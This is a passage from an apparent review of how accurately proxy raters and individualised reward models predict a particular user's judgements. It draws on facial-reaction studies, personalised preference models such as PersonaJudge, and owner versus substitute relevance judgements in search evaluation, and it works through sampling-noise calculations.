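The proxies and the model judged the same episodes with different information. The proxies could watch the taxi approach a block and see the participant tense up or relax, while the model had only measurements of the face from the moment of the event onwards. But the model was trained on films labelled with the payouts, including other episodes from the same participants, and the proxies' task included no such examples. Because of these differences, the study can't show whether the model reads faces better than people do.

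### What the proxy test measured

The authors took the model's place in this test. Their average of 0.209 measures how well six people could read reward from others' faces. It doesn't estimate how well an outsider's labels could replace a target user's, because the authors didn't supply labels for testing the model and nobody asked them how they would have felt about the taxi's driving.

They were also unusual proxies because they had designed the game, knew that the three values were +6, −1 and −5, and hoped to find a signal. Strangers might have done worse, and people with practice at reading faces might have done better.

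A larger problem is that the correct answers came from the payouts, and no participant gave a reward judgement. Someone who found crashes funny, or did not care about losing a dollar, could have shown feelings that didn't match the payout, and a proxy who read those feelings correctly would have been marked wrong. Even a perfect reader of the participants' feelings might therefore not have scored 1. The study doesn't show how often such mismatches occurred.

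Despite these reservations, the first proxy's success is good evidence that the films contained usable information, and the other proxies' poor scores do little to weaken that evidence.

### Human baselines before and since

*Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (Albanie and Vedaldi, 2016) preceded EMPATHIC and had a similar ground truth. It used the game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants hold a box containing an unknown prize and open other boxes to find out which prizes it does not contain. Opening a box with a small prize is good news because it raises the average of the remaining prizes, so the researchers could calculate whether each event was good or bad. People who saw only the contestants' faces guessed correctly 62% of the time.

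Albanie and Vedaldi also reported AUC, the probability that a rater or model scores a randomly chosen good event above a randomly chosen bad one. Chance is 0.5. Individual raters averaged 0.71, a committee of raters reached 0.78 and the best model reached 0.79. Combining proxy raters helped, as expected if some of their errors were independent, but many were not. Fleiss' kappa among the raters was 0.491, which means they agreed on about 75% of clips if they used both labels equally often. Raters who were each right 62% of the time and made independent errors would have agreed on only 53%. The raters apparently misread many of the same faces, perhaps including those of contestants who smiled ironically at bad luck.

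*Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) improved on both studies by collecting ratings from the users themselves. Sixty people in virtual reality followed a robot guide that sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way. At intervals the simulation paused and they rated the robot from 1 to 5 on how competent it was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. The researchers then paid 100 outsiders to predict these ratings for 120 eight-second excerpts, with a bonus for each correct answer. They showed every excerpt as a computer rendering of the user's face, as a moving map of the robot and its surroundings, and as both together. Ten outsiders judged each version.

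From the face alone, the outsiders predicted the exact competence rating 19% of the time, slightly less than the 21% expected from random draws. They reached 40% with the map alone and 42% with both. This suggests that proxies need to see what the user is reacting to, which the proxies in EMPATHIC saw only in disguised form. The users' real faces may still have been informative, because the outsiders saw an avatar that may have lost subtle expressions.

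Zhang and colleagues also trained several models on the remaining data. The one that generally did best predicted 52% of competence ratings exactly from the map and face together, ten percentage points more than the outsiders. But unlike the outsiders, it had learned from other ratings by the same 60 users. The gap may also depend on the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to poor versus acceptable, the outsiders' F1 scores were between 0.64 and 0.69. (F1 is high only if a rater finds most cases of a label and is usually right when using it.) Models predicting for users they had not seen averaged 0.62 on this simpler task, though on a different set of excerpts. The model tended to do better than the outsiders when the robot stuck to one main behaviour, and worse when the robot changed behaviour or the user reacted unusually.

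The closest recent equivalent to EMPATHIC's proxy test gave a more discouraging result. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) filmed 40 people talking to a robot that explained recipes and made scripted errors, such as interrupting or giving irrelevant information. After replying to each of the robot's remarks, users pressed a button to indicate whether the remark had seemed like a mistake, which gave the researchers first-party labels. Their best model predicted these labels from the users' faces with an AUC of 0.48, which is no better than chance. A similar model reached 0.78 on short clips of obvious confusion, so the method could work when expressions were clear.

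Seventeen outsiders then watched the same 20 silent clips. On average they labelled 56% of the clips correctly, whereas labelling every clip "no mistake" would have scored 70%. They caught half of the mistakes and correctly labelled 59% of the other clips "no mistake", for a balanced accuracy of about 55%. Individual scores ranged from 35% to 70%, but with only 20 clips each, 17 equally skilled raters would be expected to vary about that much. Fleiss' kappa was −0.012, so these raters agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, unlike the game-show raters, who agreed with one another and were often wrong together.

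Janssens and colleagues conclude that users often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The study supports this for silent video of scripted conversations, but having a button to press may have made users less inclined to show their reactions. The outsiders' instructions were also slightly confusing, because they were told to mark a mistake if the user looked confused, but also if they themselves thought the robot had said something wrong. The second instruction could lead them to give their own judgement when the aim was to predict the user's.

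Human baselines like these do not seem to be routine. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) compares its predictions of how competent a robot seems with those of an earlier model. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) uses human judgements as the standard rather than as a baseline. Sixty observers described the emotions of people in 36 videos of handovers with robots, and models scored well if their descriptions were similar. If the observers mistook someone's concentration for anger, a model that made the same mistake would score higher than one that correctly identified concentration. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), a competition to detect errors in conversations with robots, distinguishes between departures from the robot's intended behaviour and errors that the user perceives. It defines user-perceived errors by visible behaviour, such as interrupting the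 robot to correct it, so the definition excludes cases where users notice a mistake and say nothing.

A proxy test like the one in EMPATHIC would make little sense for some newer signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trains a simulated robot arm on rewards decoded from people's brain activity. An untrained rater cannot tell from a recording of brain activity how the person felt, so the rater's failure would not show whether the recording contained that information.

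Researchers have also continued to find that familiar people's reactions are easier to interpret. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) detected robot errors from bystanders' expressions using a camera worn on the neck, and their model worked especially well on people whose reactions were in its training data. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success within individuals but did not test its models on new people. *STARS* (2026) uses different people for training and testing in the data from the 60 virtual-reality users, but it reserves only 4% of them, or two or three people, for testing.

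## How prediction accuracy varies from one participant to the next

To find out whose judgements a model predicts badly, researchers have to collect first-party labels from each target user and score the model separately on each set. Most of the studies of facial reactions had too few events per person for this. Some studies of individualised reward models have more data per person, but even their per-person scores are less precise than they appear.

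### A reward model made from a conversation

One way to fit a reward model to Ana is to tell a language model what she wants. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method using GPT-3. The prompt describes the task, gives a few examples that the user has judged, describes what the agent has just done, and asks whether it fits the user's wishes. A "yes" becomes a reward of 1 and a "no" becomes a reward of 0. When the prompt contained a single example from a bargaining game, removing the user's explanation lowered labelling accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

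Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot with ten users. Each user chose a negotiating style, such as "stubborn" or "polite", then picked three sample negotiations and explained whether each one showed that style. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the yes-or-no labels reversed. When users rated how well each agent matched their chosen style, the agent trained on the original labels averaged 3.72 out of 5 and the other averaged 1.56. These ratings come from the target users themselves, but beating an agent trained to do the opposite is an easy test. The averages also don't show how much the results differed between users.

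Blair and colleagues added a conversation intended to help users work out what they want. The system sorts a pool of clips into clusters and shows Ana the most typical clip from each. She says whether the agent was respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features of the clips she is basing her judgements on and suggests others she might consider. She responds to both, and if this changes her mind she can go through the clips again, as seven of the 21 participants in the first study did.

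Next, the system predicts Ana's labels for a second pool of clips. It picks the clip with the most uncertain prediction, where the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest, and asks her to judge and explain that one too. The whole conversation then becomes part of a prompt that the language model uses to predict her label for a new clip, given a text version of the clip. Blair and colleagues call the result a verbal reward model. They used gpt-3.5, which much stronger language models have since replaced, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of what the method could achieve today.

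### Respectful agents and driving dilemmas

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether the apple-picking agent was respectful on a grid where each agent owned one orchard. In the second, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 clips or dilemmas, which were the same for everyone in that study. The researchers kept 20 of these for testing and used the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison, some on one participant's labels and others on everyone's.

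| Model | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Driving (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the participant's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Own labels, dilemmas shown as images | – | 67% |
| Everyone's labels, dilemmas shown as images | – | 77% |

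The dialogue raised accuracy by 9 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points in the second (4 to 27). The reward model needed only four judged examples from each participant in the first study and six in the second. With these few examples, it predicted judgements about respect well, but a small network trained on 30 labels from the same person was much more accurate on the driving dilemmas.

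### Why pooling failed in one study and worked in the other

The pooled network for respect had 21 times as many labels as each individual network but still did no better than chance. Blair and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what participants meant by respect. They found that participants used 12 features to decide, including whether the agent stayed in its own orchard and whether it picked up other agents' rubbish. One person relied on a single feature, three people used seven each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Fleiss' kappa was 0.336, compared with 0.460 in the driving study. Eight of the nine participants in the driving study considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the law.

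A pooled network receives no information about whose label it is predicting, so it has to give everyone the same answer for a given clip. This works well if people mostly agree and badly if they don't. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation for a score of 48%. If two raters each use a label equally often, the balanced accuracy of one rater's labels as predictions of the other's is

(1 + κ) / 2

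which for a kappa of 0.336 is about 67%. A network that had merely learned to imitate one typical participant would therefore have scored well above chance for the others.

The network probably also had trouble learning anything from so few clips. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a longer account of the same two studies, reports 630 pooled labels, but these covered only 30 different clips because pooling added more opinions about each clip, not more clips. Some participants' rules also depended on the order of events, such as whether the agent collected rubbish before eating an apple, and such rules are hard to learn from 30 examples. The network may also have learned to give the more common label almost every time, which would explain a score near 50%.

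The driving networks had an easier task. One version received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers describing its relevant features, and the individual and pooled networks then did about equally well. When the networks received images instead, the pooled version's accuracy stayed at 77%, while that of the individual networks fell to 67%. Pooling therefore helped most when the participants agreed fairly well and the material was hard to learn from.

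The same formula estimates how accurately one randomly chosen participant's labels would predict another's. For respect, the estimate is 67%, almost the same as the reward model's 68%. For driving, it is 73%, which is better than the reward model's 65% if participants chose "stay" and "swerve" about equally often. So Ben's own labels would predict Ana's about as well as the model does, without Ben knowing anything about her.

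A random proxy would still be a weak judge of the model. If labels are evenly split and errors are independent, a 68% accurate model of respect would score only about 56% against the proxy's labels. These figures are also averages over all pairs of participants, so a random proxy would do worse for people with an unusual idea of respect, to whom an individualised model is most useful.

### Real differences and sampling noise

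Suppose a reward model is right about 68% of a participant's labels in the long run. Its score on 20 test clips has a standard error of

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. If the model were equally accurate for all 21 participants, their scores would still typically range from about 48% to 88%, and one or two people would probably score 50% or less. Anyone reading a list of these scores could easily conclude that the model had failed some participants and understood others very well.

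Balanced accuracy is even noisier when one label is rare. If Ana calls 16 of the 20 clips respectful, half of the model's score depends on the other four, and the standard error rises to about 13 points.

To estimate how much accuracy really differs between people, the sampling variance has to come out of the observed variance:

real variance ≈ observed variance − *a*(1 − *a*) / *n*

where *a* is the average accuracy and *n* is the number of test items per person. The square root of the result is the standard deviation that would remain if everyone had labelled an unlimited number of items. If the result is negative, the scores vary no more than chance alone would make them.

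Blair and colleagues do not list participants' scores, but their confidence intervals can be used to estimate roughly how much the scores vary. For the individual networks in the respect study, the interval (53% to 65%) implies a standard deviation of about 14 points across the 21 participants. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 11 points if the labels were evenly split and nearly 14 if they were split 16 to 4. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a standard deviation of 3 to 9 points for real differences between participants. For the individual networks in the driving study (74% to 84%), the observed standard deviation is about 8 points, less than the 9 expected from noise.

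This subtraction may remove too much, because all the participants in a study judged the same test items. An unusually hard set of clips would lower everyone's score without adding to the differences between participants. The real differences could therefore be somewhat larger than these estimates.

In the respect study, the interval of 5 to 13 points for the average gain from the dialogue implies that individual participants' gains had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If one model was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the clips, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points, so there is no sign that reflection helped some people more than others. In the driving study, the interval is lopsided, from 8 points below the average gain to 15 above it, which suggests that one or two of the nine participants gained far more than the rest.

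More labels would settle the matter. Reducing the standard error for one person to 5 points takes about 87 test clips, which a person would label in 24 minutes at the pace of the participants in the respect study.

### People hidden by the average

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested their models on 60 items per person and published each person's results. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". Twenty-one annotators did each task, including ten who did both, and each made 100 judgements per task, for a total of 4,200 across the two tasks.

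The researchers built PersonaJudge, a system that gives a language model up to eight of a person's earlier judgements and has it predict a new one. The model first predicts whether the person has a preference and, if so, which answer they prefer. Adding records of mouse movements and clicks generally made predictions worse, while adding spoken explanations made them better. Annotators gave these explanations while watching a replay of their own session. Explaining a judgement took about five minutes, compared with one minute to make it.

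He and colleagues recommend a version that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples. It correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness judgements and 55.8% of helpfulness judgements, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same language model with no examples. They tried 64 combinations of language model, type of example and number of examples, so the best results probably overstate accuracy slightly. The table applies the noise calculation to their figures. Its last three columns are standard deviations across annotators, in percentage points.

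| Task | Examples | Mean accuracy | Observed | Expected from noise | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | None | 48.2% | 12.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Harmlessness | Eight | 58.1% | 11.6 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| Helpfulness | None | 50.0% | 10.4 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Helpfulness | Eight | 55.8% | 6.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 |

For harmlessness, the differences in accuracy between people are real and large, and personal examples hardly reduced them. For helpfulness, nearly all of the remaining spread could be noise, but with 21 people the true standard deviation could still be as high as 7 points.

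Average accuracy can hide large differences between annotators. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted only 18% of one annotator's harmlessness judgements (11 out of 60), but 63% of another's. Its accuracy on helpfulness was also lowest for the first annotator, at 28%. This is probably because that annotator often chose "neutral", which the model rarely predicted. On harmlessness, annotators as a group chose "neutral" 44% of the time, while the model chose it only 2% of the time.

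Personal examples raised this annotator's score to 63%, averaged over all the types and numbers of examples tried with that language model. The mean for all 21 people over the same combinations rose only from 48% to 50%. Accuracy rose for nine people and fell for twelve, with a largest gain of 45 points and a largest loss of 13.

A model that predicts a person's views on helpfulness well may be poor at predicting what that person considers harmful. Among the ten people who did both tasks, accuracy on one had little relationship with accuracy on the other (a correlation of 0.18), although with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. How often a person chose "neutral" was more consistent across the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.73.

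PersonaJudge was also less accurate for people who often disagreed with the other annotators, and random human proxies would serve these people poorly too. He et al. collected three people's judgements of each conversation. Excluding conversations on which all three differed, an individual's harmlessness label departed from the majority 20.2% of the time. When three people split two to one, one person departs from the majority but two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two randomly chosen annotators disagreed twice as often as this and agreed on about 60% of these items. For helpfulness, they agreed on about 53%. Averaged over all 64 combinations, PersonaJudge correctly predicted 49.0% of harmlessness labels and 52.7% of helpfulness labels on the same items. A random fellow annotator giving their own opinion would therefore have predicted harmlessness judgements better than PersonaJudge,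 and helpfulness judgements about as well.

Personal examples carried some information about the individual. When the researchers gave the language model another annotator's examples, accuracy fell by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. But averaged over all combinations, PersonaJudge was not significantly better than always guessing the label a person used most. He and colleagues did not measure retest consistency, so it's hard to say how much accuracy could have improved.

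### More people or more labels from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study a way to fit a reward model to a new user from a handful of comparisons. They assume that people care about the same set of features but give them different weights. The reward that Ana gets from an answer is then

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

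where each *f* measures a feature of the answer and each *w* is how much Ana likes or dislikes that feature. The model learns the features from many raters' comparisons, and nobody has to name them. When Ana arrives, the features stay fixed and the model has only to learn her weights.

Their theory separates the same two sources of variation as the noise calculation. Let *m* raters each judge *n* pairs of answers. Write *W* for the average variance in the model's errors within one rater's judgements, and *B* for the variance between raters in the model's average error. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's error on the collected data can be from its error on the whole population. When there are many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

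√((*W*/*n* + *B*) / *m*)

Collecting more judgements from each rater reduces only the first term, while adding raters reduces both. For a fixed number of judgements, the limit is therefore lowest when each one comes from a different, randomly chosen person.

This is good advice for estimating average accuracy, but it makes it harder to identify the people a model predicts poorly. Suppose a model's mean accuracy is 68% and its true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 420 labels, testing 21 people on 20 items each gives a standard error of about 3.1 points for the mean, while testing 420 people on one item each lowers it to 2.3 points. However, one label per person is not enough to estimate how accuracy varies between people. A developer who also wants usable individual scores has to accept a less precise average.

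Barreto and colleagues simulated their users, so their experiments do not measure how prediction accuracy varies between people. Each simulated user liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Two general language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten examples. The researchers tested 500 simulated users, but their error bars show variation between five training runs, not between users. In another experiment, existing reward models served as the users. Each had been trained on human preferences and reflected the average of many people's, which would have removed much of the individual variation.

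### When people use different scales

Per-person scores are harder to compare when people give ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate video clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. Participants chose their own number of rating classes, which ranged from 4 to 12. The average was 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopper, each with a standard deviation of 2.3. Some participants put only one clip in a class. They also often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar scores from the task's built-in reward function, even though everyone received the same guidance on what counted as good behaviour.

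A model that guessed exact ratings at random would be right 25% of the time for a person who used 4 classes, but only 8% of the time for a person who used 12. A lower score for the second person would not mean that the model captured their judgements less well. Comparing the order in which the person and the model rank the clips, for instance with Kendall's tau, removes most of this problem. The same applies when comparing proxies with target users, since Ben's 8 out of 12 and Ana's 3 out of 4 could express the same opinion.

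Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each participant's ratings and used these models to train agents, but they judged the agents by the built-in reward, so their results don't show how well each model predicted its own participant's ratings. The results do show that people rate the same behaviour differently.

### Accurate rankings and useful output

Most of these studies score a model on whether it picks the option a person preferred, but the model is usually meant to help a system produce things the person likes. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate picks lead to better-liked output in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They used personalised reward models to steer a language model as it wrote, adding the reward to the score of each possible next word.

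The steering often failed to preserve what the reward model had learned. On a set of preferences between summaries, one method ranked 83% of pairs correctly, and the combined score used for writing still ranked 81% correctly. Another method's accuracy fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%. Across methods, Kendall's tau between the two accuracies was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Only eight methods had both scores, so these correlations are imprecise, but the individual failures are large.

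Rezk and colleagues also had language models write titles for researchers' abstracts, and judged the quality of each title by its similarity to the researcher's own, mainly in shared words. Reward models whose ranking accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost identical quality by this measure. But a researcher might have been just as happy with a title that shared few words with the original, so the comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had rated the generated titles themselves.

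On PRISM, a collection of many people's preferences between chatbot answers, they found that a reward model trained on everyone's preferences reached 77.9% accuracy, while the best personalised one reached 74.3%. The pooled model could learn from about 27,000 judgements by 1,232 people, compared with only 30 clips in the respect study. The 139 people used to evaluate personalisation had an average of only 14.5 judgements each to divide between fitting and testing. Even if all of these had been used for testing, one person's score would have had a standard error of about 11 points, which is too imprecise to identify who would have been better off with a model of their own.

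## Owners and substitutes judging the same search or conversation

Researchers who build individualised reward models rarely ask a second person to stand in for the user and then compare their judgements. Search engine researchers have done so for decades, because they need people to judge which results are relevant to a query and can seldom ask the person who typed it. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) lists four kinds of judges: the searcher, a subject specialist, an information professional, and a bystander such as a student. Tests use searchers least because they are the hardest to recruit.

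A relevance judgement is a reward judgement about a search result. The person who made the query, often called its owner, is the target user, and anyone else who judges the results is a proxy rater.

### Judging your own queries and other people's

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (2013), Chouldechova and Mease asked paid US assessors to look through their Google history and submit a query they had made for their own reasons. The researchers collected 23,530 queries over 19 weeks. In each experiment, assessors saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side and picked the list they would prefer if they had issued the query, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors chosen at random. Assessors were not told whose query they were judging, so owners could recognise their own only from memory.

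The researchers also needed to know which list was better. They assumed that Google's ranking is better, on average, than any rearrangement of it. They therefore made the worse list by rearranging the better one. An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list.

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Non-owners needed | Saving |
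|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result 1, then 12–20 | Result 1, then 42–50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Top ten | Top ten, with two results from places 2–5 and two from places 6–10 swapped | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Top ten | Top ten, with results 11 and 12 inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Result 1, then 12–20 | The same, with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
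| 5 | Top ten | Top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

Owners had a higher average score than non-owners in all five experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in Experiments 1, 2 and 5. The difference was always small, ranging from 0.003 to 0.049 on a scale from −1 to 1. Non-owners also preferred the better list in every experiment, so Google would have reached the right conclusion each time with enough non-owner raters.

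The last three columns show what the difference is worth. If *m* is the average score and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, the average becomes distinguishable from zero with about

(1.96 × *s* / *m*)²

assessors. A slightly stronger preference can therefore save many assessors. In Experiment 5, the owners' preference was about a third stronger relative to its noise, and 24 owners did the work of 43 non-owners. (An experiment of exactly this size would still miss the difference about half the time. A more cautious design would need more assessors of both kinds, but the percentage saving would be the same.)

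Knowing the purpose of the query helped owners judge the lists. In Experiment 1, they were more likely than non-owners to prefer one list, but they chose the worse list about as often. In Experiment 5, they chose the worse list less often than non-owners did.

Some of the owners' advantage might come from memory. The better list in Experiments 2, 3 and 5 was Google's actual top ten, which owners could have seen when they first made the query. Chouldechova and Mease designed Experiment 1 to avoid this, so its 21% saving is the safest evidence that owners judge better. But memory would also have helped owners in Experiment 3, where they had almost no advantage, so its effect was probably small.

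Chouldechova and Mease treated the list that is better on average as the right answer, so an owner with a good reason to prefer the other list counted as wrong. This measure differs slightly from proxy accuracy, and they do not report how often a non-owner picked the same list as the owner.

### The sixth experiment

The sixth experiment compared two real versions of Google's search algorithm on 4,420 queries, and nobody knew which was better. Human assessors had earlier reacted fairly negatively to the change, while data from live traffic had been much closer to neutral. In the new experiment, non-owners were again negative and owners were roughly neutral, a significant difference.

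If live traffic reflects what searchers want, the usual proxies had been misleading Google, and collecting more of their judgements would not have corrected the error. This is a more serious failure than in the other experiments, where larger numbers of non-owners were enough. But the evidence is thin. Chouldechova and Mease could not disclose what the change was or publish the traffic data, and they acknowledge that this makes their argument unconvincing to readers. They also studied this change because Google's evaluation methods gave conflicting evidence about it, although those methods had mostly agreed in the past.

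None of the lists was personalised. Chouldechova and Mease expect a much larger gap between owners and non-owners when results depend on the owner's location, history or friends, perhaps large enough to make non-owners useless for many experiments. An individualised reward model is closer to personalised search than to the lists they tested.

### How often a substitute matches the owner

Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) measured proxy accuracy in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches they had recently made or were about to make. One was closed, with a single answer, such as the year the original Vienna State Opera House was completed. The other was open, such as what led to the 2008 recession. Participants explained why they wanted the information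 and what would make a page relevant. They then judged 15 web pages for each of their own searches and for each of four of other people's. For 16 of the searches, five substitutes judged the same pages as the owner.

Substitutes gave the same verdict as the owner on 79% of pages, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 84% for closed searches and 75% for open ones. These substitutes worked from criteria the owner had written, which is more guidance than most proxies get.

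Adding substitutes did not improve agreement with the owner. The majority verdict of all five also matched the owner on 79% of pages, but would have matched on 93% if their errors had been independent. All five agreed with the owner on about half of the pages, and most of them disagreed with the owner on about a fifth.

Interviews suggest why so many substitutes made the same mistakes. The substitutes often could not tell whether to take the owner's description literally or broadly. Owners also had reasons that the description left out, and some marked pages partly by whether the information was new to them. Substitutes cannot know what the owner has already read, so adding four more would not solve this problem.

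Wakeling and colleagues find this level of agreement reassuring for people who compare search systems, but it is less reassuring for anyone testing a model of one person's judgements. If a model matched 80% of an owner's verdicts, a substitute matched 79%, and their errors were independent, the model would match about 67% of the substitute's verdicts.

### Different judgements, similar rankings

Most search evaluations are run to find the best of several systems, and substitutes do this much better than their disagreements would suggest. The standard evidence comes from Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), which used data from TREC, a series of workshops run by the US standards agency NIST in which competing systems search the same documents on the same topics. For each of 48 topics, the person who wrote it judged the documents,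 and two other assessors then judged a sample of them.

The judges disagreed a great deal about which documents were relevant. One measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis of the data, reports that overlap with the topic's author was 0.42 for one substitute and 0.49 for the other in the sample that Voorhees used. This sample made agreement look better than it was because it contained most of the relevant documents but few of the irrelevant ones. For the full set of documents, the paper estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35.

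The first substitute and the author gave the same verdict on an estimated 91% of documents, but mainly because both rejected the many irrelevant ones. The first substitute accepted only about half of the documents the author considered relevant, which the overall agreement rate would not have shown.

Even so, the systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever judgements Voorhees used. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.938, so about 97% of pairs of systems kept the same order. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* reports similar results with other sets of queries, performance measures and types of assessor, and with a group's opinion in place of an individual's.

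*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a newer test from 2019. The test has 43 queries from Bing's search logs, with no description of what the searcher wanted, and judges grade short passages from 0 to 3. Eight academics who study search regraded the passages, with two assigned to each query. Agreement between the original judge and the two new ones (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across four groups of queries, and from 0.31 to 0.44 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not.

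Some judges interpreted the same query differently. One query was about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that cerebral palsy causes. One judge imagined someone who had a sibling with cerebral palsy and wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and only wanted the connection between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody asked the person who had typed the query. The original judge had not typed it either, so this study compares substitutes with other substitutes.

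The rankings of systems again stayed fairly similar. Using only the new judges' grades, Kendall's tau with the original ranking averaged 0.879, so about 94% of pairs of systems kept their order. But some systems moved a lot, particularly those that used large language models or were trained on their output. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly, while RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate larger ones, often rose.

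Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned some systems to the original judges' preferences by testing on the same judgements for years. A system that benefited from this shared bias would do worse when the judges change. For GPT-4o, however, they think a more likely cause is that the model is sensitive to the order in which it receives the documents.

Parry and colleagues also scored the new judges against the original judge, as if the new judges were search systems. They used nDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are the best ones in the best order. The new judges' average grades scored 0.81, and the leading search systems have reached 0.78 to 0.80. They warn that a system scoring much above 0.81 may have learned one judge's reading of the queries without getting better at search. The same result would be desirable in a model of Ana's judgements, because the model is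 supposed to learn her particular reading.

### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, distinguished owning a topic from knowing the subject. Gold judges had created the topics and were experts in the task, silver judges were experts who had not created the topics, and bronze judges were neither. Agreement between the three groups was low, although Chouldechova and Mease note that silver judges agreed with gold judges more than bronze judges did. Changing the judges had small but consistent effects on the systems' scores and ranking. Bailey and colleagues prefer gold judges and conclude that bronze judges may not be adequate substitutes, because using them changes how systems compare.

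Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008), in *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments*, found that general assessors gave shallower and less accurate ratings than experts on specialist queries, and disagreed more often about what a query meant. The general assessors often seemed to give up and look for matching keywords, so they would presumably have rated a search system that matched keywords well more highly than the experts would have.

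By contrast, Wakeling and colleagues found that substitutes who knew more about a topic, or were more interested in it, agreed with the owner no more than the others did. They could easily have missed an effect, because most of the substitutes knew very little about the topics, with a median self-rating for knowledge of 1 out of 7.

Developers can get a silver judge for medical queries by hiring a doctor, but no profession trains people in Ana's idea of respect. The closest thing to a silver judge would be someone who knows her well. A stranger such as Ben is a bronze judge, however carefully he works.

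### When rankings survive and one person's score does not

The results for search systems do not carry over to individualised reward models, because a search evaluation averages over many people's queries. Suppose System A beats System B by 5 points on average when owners judge the results, and replacing an owner with a substitute changes the gap on that owner's query by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 50 queries from 50 owners, these changes largely cancel out, and their average has a standard deviation of 10 / √50, or about 1.4 points. A would therefore almost certainly stay ahead.

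Now suppose the systems are two models of Ana's judgements, and Ben replaces her. There is only one owner and one substitute, so the 10 points do not shrink. Whether Ben labels fifty clips or five thousand, the worse model would still score higher about 31% of the time.

Averaging over people does not remove errors that the substitutes share, such as the non-owners' apparent dislike of the change in Google's sixth experiment.

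Even a correct ranking shows little about how good the systems are. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the new judgements generally lowered the systems' scores but left most of the systems in the same order. Someone choosing a search engine can ignore the drop, since all the candidates' scores fall together. But Ana's developers may have only one model, and they need the score itself to decide whether the model predicts her judgements well enough to use.

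Ben's labels are therefore most useful for comparing models of Ana that are far apart in quality and unlikely to share his mistakes. They also help when developers want an average over many target users, each with a different proxy.

### Satisfaction with a conversation

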